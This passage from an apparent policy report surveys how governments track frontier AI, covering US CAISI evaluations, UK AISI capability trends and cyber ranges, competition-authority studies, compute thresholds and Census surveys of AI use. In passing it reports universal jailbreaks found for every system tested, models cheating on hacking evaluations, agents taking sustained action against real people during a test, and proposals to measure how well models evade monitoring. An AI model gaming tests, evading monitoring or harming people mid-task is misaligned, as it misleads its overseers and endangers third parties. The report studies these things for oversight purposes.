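The Journal reported that the instruction to CAISI came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker choose one. Developers may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to keep the findings private, and the order allows for confidentiality protections.

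Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted much of the security case in a letter to the White House on 30 June. In the letter, included in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and asked that CAISI work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and the companies that build tests. Businesses could also read about DeepSeek's security weaknesses before deciding whether to use its models.

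The case for secrecy is strongest for a closed model that its developer has not yet released, because publication could reveal a danger that few people know about. It is much weaker for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, which attackers can download and try, while a small hospital deciding how urgently to update its software is unlikely to run a 32-step simulation itself. An evaluator can also keep its tests secret and still publish the scores. CAISI withheld the PortBench tasks but published every model's result, which protected the test and let outsiders compare the findings with other indexes.

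Errors in unpublished assessments are harder to catch. In October, the Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The federation proposed using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. It also wanted NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These changes would take time and money. They would improve the classified assessments but would not show anyone outside government a trend in model capabilities.

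### The center at the end of 2026

CAISI still describes itself on its page as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, and says it is responsible for "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November carried by ABC News, put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

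Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, although the center formally belongs to the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the center more influence and perhaps more money. In September, Trump had asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News noted that the administration had not yet explained how it would check whether they were complying.

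## The United Kingdom: turning tests of single models into trends

CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has tested frontier models since November 2023. In December 2025 it published its first public overview of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report covers more than 30 models but does not identify which model got which score. Most of its charts pool models from several companies and track the best result so far. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report was meant to counter hype and misinformation about what these models can do.

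Like CAISI, the institute draws its data from tests of one model at a time. Developers let it query saved versions of their models, called checkpoints, sometimes before release or with different safeguards from the public version. It gives the models exam questions, long written tasks and simulated computer networks to attack, and has experts try to break the models' safeguards.

### How to compute a doubling time

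CAISI places models on a common scale with item response scoring. AISI's best-known trend instead uses a unit that anyone can understand, the time a task would take a human expert. In 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. The calculation, which follows a method from the research nonprofit METR, has four steps:

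1. Give every task a length. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
2. Run each model on all the tasks and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a curve to the results, which usually falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. That length is the model's time horizon.
4. Take the models that were the most capable at their release, plot their horizons against their release dates, and fit an exponential curve.

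The exponential curve has the form

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

- H(t) is the best model's time horizon t months after the start of the series.
- H₀ is the horizon at the start.
- d is the doubling time in months.

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the curve into a straight line, log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d, with a slope of 1/d.

A time horizon means little without its success rate. For example, a hypothetical model might have odds of solving a task equal to 80 divided by the task's length in minutes. It would have an 80% chance of solving a 20-minute task (odds of 4 to 1), a 50% chance on an 80-minute task (even odds), and a 20% chance on a 320-minute task (odds of 1 to 4). Its time horizon would therefore be 20 minutes at an 80% success rate and 80 minutes at 50%.

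Suppose three models set successive records for the 80% horizon: 10 minutes in month 0, 20 minutes in month 5, and 40 minutes in month 12. Each record is double the last. The best-fitting straight line rises by about 0.165 doublings a month, so d is 1/0.165, or about six months.

### Faster than eight months

AISI revised the eight-month figure within a few months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gave an estimate of 4.7 months, which the institute had reached internally in February. Horizons grow almost threefold in a year at the old rate and almost sixfold at the new one. Part of the change may come from the choice of period. The 2025 chart went back to early 2023, while the new estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

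Two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat even the faster trend. AISI could not say by how much, because its test had too few hard tasks to distinguish a time horizon of 20 hours from one of 100. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

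The institute could still calculate horizons only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeeded too often for the method to work. But the limit also hides some of their ability, because recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens, as AISI found in work with the security firm Irregular. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, showed that the limit also affects how fast the field seems to move. The Decoder reported that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a tester who allows more tokens will measure faster progress.

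A doubling time of 4.7 months therefore reflects both the models and the test. The upward trend is much more certain than the exact rate. AISI's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out, and METR's separate data on software tasks gave 4.2 months over a similar period. Cheating is another source of error, because a model that finds a shortcut can pass a test without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. According to its list of publications, AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

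For the strongest models, AISI now relies more on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. In the 2025 report, models could increasingly complete the easiest of one range's first three stages, but rarely the next two. By May 2026, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed both ranges the institute was then using. Neither range had active defenders, so the institute built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency.

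The hardest of these, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the public versions may do less. Because both models solved it every time, this range, too, can no longer show which is better.

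### The other findings of 2025

AISI said in 2025 that it would publish the Trends Report regularly, but its list of publications included no second edition as of late November 2026. The results below therefore date from 2025, and today's models probably do better on most of the capability tests.

| Area | What AISI measured | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Success on tasks that would take an expert at least an hour | Over 40% by the middle of the year, up from under 5% in late 2023 |
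| Biology knowledge | Answers to more than 280 open-ended questions, on which experts scored 38% | Best model up to 60% above the experts |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Advice on experiments that go wrong, on which biology experts scored 44% | Best models almost 90% above the experts |
| Help for novices | Whether non-experts could write a workable protocol for recovering a virus, with AI or with the internet alone | Odds of success 4.7 times higher with AI (95% interval not stated; reported range 2.8 to 7.9) |
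| Self-replication | 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power | Over 60% success for two models, up from under 5% in early 2023 |
| Safeguards | Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes for one model, over 7 hours for another released six months later |

The biology percentages are relative to the expert score. A model 60% above an expert score of 38% gets about 61% of the marks, so it still gets many questions wrong. The novice result is a ratio of odds. If one in five people using only the internet wrote a workable protocol, the same ratio would mean a little over half of those using AI would too.

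AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many kinds of malicious request, for every system it tested. It also compared models' general capability with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them, which it could not have learned from testing a single model.

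The 2025 report put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. Both figures came from outside data, four months from Artificial Analysis's index and eight from METR. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, based on the institute's own hacking tests. The two ranges measure different things, so the proper comparison for the newer one is the gap of six to ten months that the institute's hacking tests had shown for most of 2025.

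The July result also varied with the type of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI also found a four-month gap in hacking. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute gave the network result less weight because it has few such networks.

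### Measuring people and agents

Capability tests do not show how people use AI, so AISI also collects usage data, most of which it can get without asking developers. For the Trends Report, it surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the British census. A third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so every week, and 4% every day. This is a single survey, so it cannot show whether reliance is growing.

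Researchers also watched a Reddit forum for users of the companion service CharacterAI. During one outage, people posted more than 30 times as often as usual, and many described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. People who join such a forum are probably more attached to the service than most users, so the posts show that some people depend on it but not how many.

In another survey, of nearly 2,500 voters, 32% of chatbot users (equivalent to 13% of eligible voters) had asked AI about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. The institute then ran experiments comparing chatbots with ordinary internet searches, and both improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. Other researchers have found less reassuring effects, and AISI treats the question as open.

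To track AI agents, the institute counted the tools available to them. It collected 27,899 public listings of connectors that let an AI system use outside software, and picked out more than 1,000 that deal with finance. A language model, with human checks, sorted these into five levels by how much they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents act, for instance by transferring assets, instead of only reading data. The method needs few resources and is easy to repeat, but a listing doesn't show whether anyone uses the tool. The institute published a larger study in spring 2026, covering 177,000 agent tools.

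### What pooling gains and loses

Leaving out names probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, since no company's score appears beside a competitor's. Pooling results also makes the field's overall trend easier to see, because companies release models at different times and any one of them may have a bad year.

The drawback is that readers cannot use the results to judge a product. The two models in the safeguards comparison appear only as A and B, so a hospital choosing between them would learn that an expert took about 40 times longer to break one model's safeguards, but not which model's. Developers and outside researchers also cannot dispute a particular score. AISI has good reason to withhold the details of its most dangerous tests, but this leaves outsiders with even less to check.

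A line showing the best result so far can never go down, so it can hide cases where newer models do worse, along with every model that was not the best of its time. The Decoder reported that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks in the institute's study of token budgets. The dates are also imprecise, because AISI plotted each model at its first release even when it had tested a later, possibly improved version. This makes some early models look better than they were, and progress since then look slower.

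The institute's 2026 publications on hacking name the models tested, as do its joint results with CAISI on Kimi K3. Readers can compare these results with other people's tests, and companies can see which models their attackers might use. The institute still hasn't named the models in its 2025 safeguard results, though those names would be more useful to a buyer.

### Access by consent

Like CAISI, AISI depends on developers' goodwill to test closed models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it this power would take legislation. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

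A gap in testing that short has little effect on a trend. A longer one could mislead, because a line showing the best results so far stays flat whether testing or progress has stopped. Even with full access, AISI often cannot retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities, so it may underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

In August the institute reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking test. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring of the systems it was testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

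The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the promised frontier AI bill has not become law. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that developers should be open about risks and that independent experts should check their work. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out these plans and promised to pass a cybersecurity bill, but did not mention one on frontier AI. It said Burnham had asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had ruled out seeking mandatory requirements for developers.

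Voluntary access has let the institute test many important models without waiting for Parliament to pass a law. A law requiring access would make testing less dependent on each company's willingness, but it might not have prevented September's interruption, because American companies would have faced a legal duty in Britain to provide access and a request from their own government to withhold it.

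### What became of the 2023 proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals for Britain would have given the government several sources of information besides model tests. Three years later, AISI has taken on parts of these proposals, but most of the rest has not been carried out.

Britain still seems to have no national public record of AI failures of the kind proposed. Burnham wants other countries to agree to a set of aims that includes prompt reporting of incidents by developers. The cybersecurity bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office, but this would not cover failures such as a tool misreading scans. A good record would also help people check official claims. For example, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham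 told MPs there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

The competition authority has reviewed the AI industry, but the government does not appear to publish the regular figures on compute that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted. When AISI studied whether larger models are more persuasive, for example, it used Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute had gone into closed models whose true scale was unknown.

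Early access to models is the nearest substitute for notice of large training runs, but it is voluntary and usually comes once there is a model to test. Notice before training would matter more now than it did in 2023. AISI's *Technical primer*, from 30 November 2026, explains that companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, which could speed up progress beyond evaluators' ability to measure it. In a letter to Burnham the day before, reported by The Straits Times, the institute wrote that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

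AISI does part of the job that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a central body to do. It tests models that many industries share, reports the flaws it finds to developers, and works with the NCSC, which advises businesses. Burnham has also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Institute also wanted the central body to gather regulators' concerns, but AISI's published trends are based on its own tests and surveys, so they would not show if a model it had tested began to fail in hospitals.

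## Tracking the industry: market studies and reports on computing power

Competition authorities in Britain and the United States have used market studies to examine who pays for AI models, whose chips they run on, and whether their developers could change supplier. Test scores do not show any of this. For a little over a year, the US government also made companies report their largest training runs and computing clusters, hoping to learn early who was about to build a powerful model.

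### Britain's reviews of foundation models

In May 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British competition and consumer law, began a review of foundation models, the large general models that companies adapt to many tasks. The CMA examined how developers compete, how their models might change competition in other markets, and what protection consumers need. It conducted the review under section 5 of the Enterprise Act 2002, which gives it a general function of gathering information. It depended on public material and on what companies chose to tell it, whereas a formal market study would have let it compel companies to hand over documents.

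The CMA was fairly hopeful in its first report, in September 2023. It concluded that competition would depend on whether new developers could get computing power, data, expertise and money, and it proposed principles to keep the market open. It was more worried in an April 2024 update. It had traced more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that companies controlling key inputs would shut out rivals, that they would use their hold on existing products to steer customers towards their own models, and that the partnerships would make both problems worse.

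The count is a good example of what landscape monitoring adds, because nobody reading a single contract would have noticed the same names recurring. It is also crude, since a minor agreement and an investment of several billion dollars each count as one.

The CMA then used its merger powers to examine some of the deals individually. In 2024 it opened inquiries into Microsoft's arrangement with the start-up Inflection and into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger but did not threaten competition. It found that the two Anthropic partnerships fell outside its merger powers, and in March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Its earlier reviews had raised concerns about the overall pattern of deals, but merger law applies only when one company has gained enough influence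 over another, and each deal in a group of looser partnerships can fall short of that threshold.

Since then the CMA has concentrated on the companies that supply or distribute AI. In July 2025 a separate investigation, this time with compulsory powers, found that competition in cloud computing was working poorly and recommended that the CMA consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In October 2025 the CMA brought Google's search business, including its AI-written summaries, under a new digital markets law. It does not seem to have published a third review of foundation models or updated its map of the partnerships since April 2024.

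### What the FTC could demand

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also covers competition and consumer protection, started later and used a stronger power. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order a company to answer written questions about its business, even if it does not suspect the company of breaking the law. This power had already proved useful in an earlier study, which found that five technology companies had completed 616 acquisitions that merger law did not require them to report. About two thirds of the deals were worth between $1 million and $25 million, and few of the 616 would have attracted attention alone.

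In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff report, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), lists five demands:

- the partnership agreements, with documents explaining the strategy behind them
- their practical effects, including decisions about new products, rights of oversight and the topics of regular meetings
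- analyses of competition, such as market shares and expected sales growth
- information on competition for the inputs that generative AI needs
- anything the companies had given other governments in similar inquiries

Press reports had already put the investments at $13.75 billion from Microsoft in OpenAI, and $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google in Anthropic. The orders obtained the terms, under which the cloud companies had received large shareholdings and some rights to revenue. To varying degrees they also had rights to be consulted, and in some cases exclusive or preferential treatment.

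The developers, in turn, had to spend a large part of the money on their investor's own cloud services. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers, the investor has risked much less than $4 billion and gained a big customer. The FTC's staff called this circular spending. They thought these commitments, along with the technical work of moving to another cloud, could make it hard for a developer to leave.

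The partnerships also gave the cloud companies information about developers whose models compete with their own. Depending on the deal, they could see a developer's finances, its customers' usage, and intellectual property related to its best models. The FTC worried about the effect on competition. This access also matters for landscape monitoring, because a handful of cloud companies hold many of the usage figures that Stein and colleagues wanted governments to collect.

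In the public version, the FTC combined or anonymised much of what it had learned to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which partnership contains which term. Readers have the same problem when the UK's AI Security Institute leaves models unnamed. The FTC staff also said that they had done no formal economic analysis and had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law.

The report, which imposed no remedy, came out on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. Two Republican commissioners supported only part of it. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported by Melissa Holyoak, stressed AI's potential to aid innovation and growth. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman within days. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*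 (2025), thought that the report and the statements gave clues to future enforcement, especially against large cloud providers. Bloomberg had already reported in November 2024 that the FTC was conducting a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses.

The FTC study soon went out of date. The companies supplied information only up to September 2024, and two months later Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic. In late 2025 Microsoft loosened its exclusive ties with OpenAI and agreed to invest in Anthropic as well, so the three pairs in the study no longer describe the industry. By Whittlestone and Clark's definition, the study was measurement, and it would become monitoring only if the FTC repeated it. Section 6(b) would allow that because it covers "annual or special" reports, and the FTC's tobacco studies have run for decades.

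### The FTC's other kind of inquiry

In 2026 the FTC questioned some of the same companies for a different purpose. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and force changes in how the company designs its models.

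| | Partnership study, 2024–2025 | Consumer protection inquiry, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the FTC asks | How do cloud companies and AI developers depend on each other? | Did this company treat its customers unfairly or deceive them? |
| Suspicion of wrongdoing | Not needed | The reason for asking |
| Evidence | Contracts, strategy papers, market analyses | Records of incidents and safeguards, executives' testimony |
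| What can follow | A public report, or better-informed enforcement later | A lawsuit or settlement that binds one company |

If the tumour-detection tool from the hospital example ran on a model from one of these developers, the partnership study might show that the hospital's supplier could not easily switch cloud providers, and the consumer inquiry might find that the developer knew of a fault and kept quiet. The second finding would be more urgent for patients, but the public may not hear of it for years, because the FTC usually keeps investigations confidential until it sues or settles. Information therefore passes more easily from the industry study to the case against a company than from the case to the study.

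Governments can also use the power to demand reports to connect the monitoring of individual systems with the monitoring of the industry. In September 2025 the FTC used section 6(b) to require seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to describe how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, particularly for harm to children. If the FTC publishes a comparison, it will use what these companies reported about monitoring their own systems to describe the wider field.

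### Why governments chose to count computing power

A market study takes about a year, and contracts don't show what a developer is about to build. Training compute seemed likely to give earlier notice. Heim (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that it rises with capability and risk, that a company can calculate it, and that outsiders can check it. Before training begins, a company also knows roughly how much compute it will use, but it learns what the model can do only after training. Heim recommended using a compute threshold as a first filter for which models to examine more closely, and basing decisions about safeguards on tests of the models.

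For the first stage of training, pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

- C is the training compute, in operations.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. In models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count.
- D is the number of tokens on which the model trains.

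Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) operations, or 9.6 × 10^25. That is just below 10^26, the figure the US government chose.

An inspector could reach a similar figure from the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and training might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 25,000 H100s perform 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in 10^7 seconds, a little under four months. An installation of that size needs a large building, a lot of electricity and an expensive order of chips, all of which are hard to hide.

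### The duty to report, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the Commerce Department. They had to describe the training, how they protected it from theft, who owned the model's weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. No known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, so the requirement was aimed at the next generation of models.

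The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster of connected chips able to perform 10^20 operations a second to report the cluster's location and total computing power. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

In January 2024 the White House announced that developers had to report their safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regular schedule, under which companies would have notified it every quarter of any qualifying training run or computing cluster planned for the next six months, then answered detailed questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. Quarterly reports from all of them would have been landscape monitoring in the strict sense, though each report would also have included details about individual models, such as test results and security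 measures.

It never started, as President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department did not finish the rule. The government also seems never to have published totals from the reports it had received, so outsiders cannot judge how useful those reports were. Trump's June 2026 order selects models by their hacking capabilities instead of their compute. Other laws still use compute thresholds. California's is 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review, and the EU AI Act's is 10^25.

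### Most Claude models fell below the line

The most serious challenge to the threshold so far came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their compute had usually been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported a clarification on social media that the figure also includes the later stages of training.

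So if Biden's reporting duty had survived unchanged, Anthropic would not have had to report most of those models. It would probably still have had to report its clusters, and the government could have lowered the threshold, as the order allowed. A smaller developer might not have had to report either its models or its clusters, since the 400-billion-parameter model above is under the training threshold and 25,000 H100s are well under the cluster threshold.

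The errors in outside estimates matter almost as much, because regulators and researchers have often had nothing better. In the same LessWrong thread, Vladimir_Nesov, a user who estimates the size of unreleased and undisclosed models, showed how one of his own estimates had gone wrong. He had put the original training of Anthropic's Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 operations, partly by working backwards from prices and likely profit margins. After Kaplan's disclosure, he cut his estimate of the hardware from the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s to 25,000, and his estimate of the active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. He also changed his assumption about the arithmetic from 8-bit to 16-bit. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second at 8 bits as at 16, so an observer who counts the chips and the days correctly can still be wrong by a factor of two.

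Better algorithms are the main reason the threshold has weakened. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single scale, much as CAISI does, and estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start. A capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 5 × 10^23 three years later, since 6³ is 216. The rate is an average with a good deal of uncertainty, and some skills probably get cheaper faster than others, but even a much slower rate would leave a fixed threshold far behind.

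Regulators could lower the threshold, but then they would have far more models to look at. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that governments would have to cope with large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold. Regulators therefore have to lower the threshold over time to keep catching the same capability, but raise it to keep catching the same number of models. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, which would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the workload steady and attention on the frontier, but it would stop covering older capabilities as they became cheap enough for almost anyone to reproduce.

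### Would another number do better?

Kaplan was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives the correct next token a probability pᵢ at each of n places in the text, then

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Developers can measure loss before the model can do anything useful for customers, and better algorithms lower it without more compute.

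OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on part of its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The geometric average of the probabilities that the newest model gave to the right token therefore rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second. A government tracking only compute could have missed this change. But tests of finished models did not show an equal acceleration, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree about why.

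Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone might push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. He would combine tests of the finished model's capabilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successor. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. These measures would be more informative, but an authority could not calculate them from electricity use.

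### The case for watching the hardware

Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Besides the final training run, developers use it to run large numbers of experiments, generate training data and serve customers. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Most of its models stayed under 10^26 operations during this growth, so a government that looked only at individual training runs would have missed most of it.

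Research compute probably says more about where capabilities are heading. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model in which the pace of progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour stays the same, quadrupling compute speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.9. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. When Tadepalli accounted for the extra compute the company would want for its more productive researchers, AI's share fell below half. The exponents are assumptions, but he argues that the main result does not depend on them. If he is right, authorities have good reason to ask how much compute a company uses for research, whatever the size of its largest model.

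*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what such a report could contain. A company would record the chip-hours and purpose of every job on its chips in a database, then publish the share of compute used for research on new capabilities. In the paper's example, that share is 66% at a company racing ahead and 20% at one that has agreed to slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. The reporting is voluntary and covers only one company, which limits its use for comparing companies.

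Kaplan's disclosure may cover less than it seems to. Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that "most" Claude models could leave out the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, which may have used more than 10^26 operations. If the most dangerous capabilities still appear first in the largest models, a high threshold can catch them then, even if it misses later models trained with less compute.

One objection is that cheaper models follow quickly. backslashN saw the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on finding large clusters, because groups with smaller, unwatched ones may soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user in the thread thought covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed, which would shorten any pause in development. Existing hardware is also spread widely. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta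 together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so reports from the leading developers alone would probably miss most of it. Including cloud companies and data centre owners would help, but would also produce many more reports about chips doing ordinary work.

The other difficulty is classifying what the chips are used for. An inspector can count chips, but a company can use the same ones to test a new training method in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, and the company decides how to label each job. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%, but auditors would need to see inside the company's computing systems, which goes well beyond anything the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

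## Surveys of AI use: the US Census Bureau's business survey

Figures on chips and contracts show how much AI companies can supply, but statistical offices use surveys to find out who uses it. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends businesses its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has included questions about AI since September 2023. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that at first 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. In the latest results, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% did. The Bureau changed the question twice in between, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

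### How the survey works

The U.S. Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and splits it into six panels, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It contacts one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so it reaches each business every 12 weeks. The sample covers businesses of all sizes with employees, except farms, religious organisations, private households and government.

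Answering is voluntary, and *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) puts the response rate at about 10 to 15%. To make up for the missing answers, the Bureau gives extra weight to the businesses that reply. For example, if 20 of 200 similar firms reply, each counts as ten. The Bureau adjusts the weights for state, sector and size, but its largest size class starts at 20 employees, so a firm with 25 staff can stand in for one with 25,000. The weights also cannot correct the results if AI users are more or less willing to reply than similar firms that don't use AI.

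The survey's advantage is that the Bureau publishes results within weeks. The Bureau's more detailed Annual Business Survey is much slower. Goldschlag notes that the AI questions in the 2023 edition covered 2020 to 2022, and the answers came out in autumn 2024. By then ChatGPT had been out for almost two years, and nearly all of the period covered was before its release.

### Two changes of wording

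Every version of the main question begins "In the last two weeks, did this business use". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), traces how the rest of the question changed. The figures from November 2025 onwards come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the consultancy Kent Applied reproduces each Census release.

| When the Bureau asked | How the question continued | Businesses answering yes |
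|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to autumn 2025 | "Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
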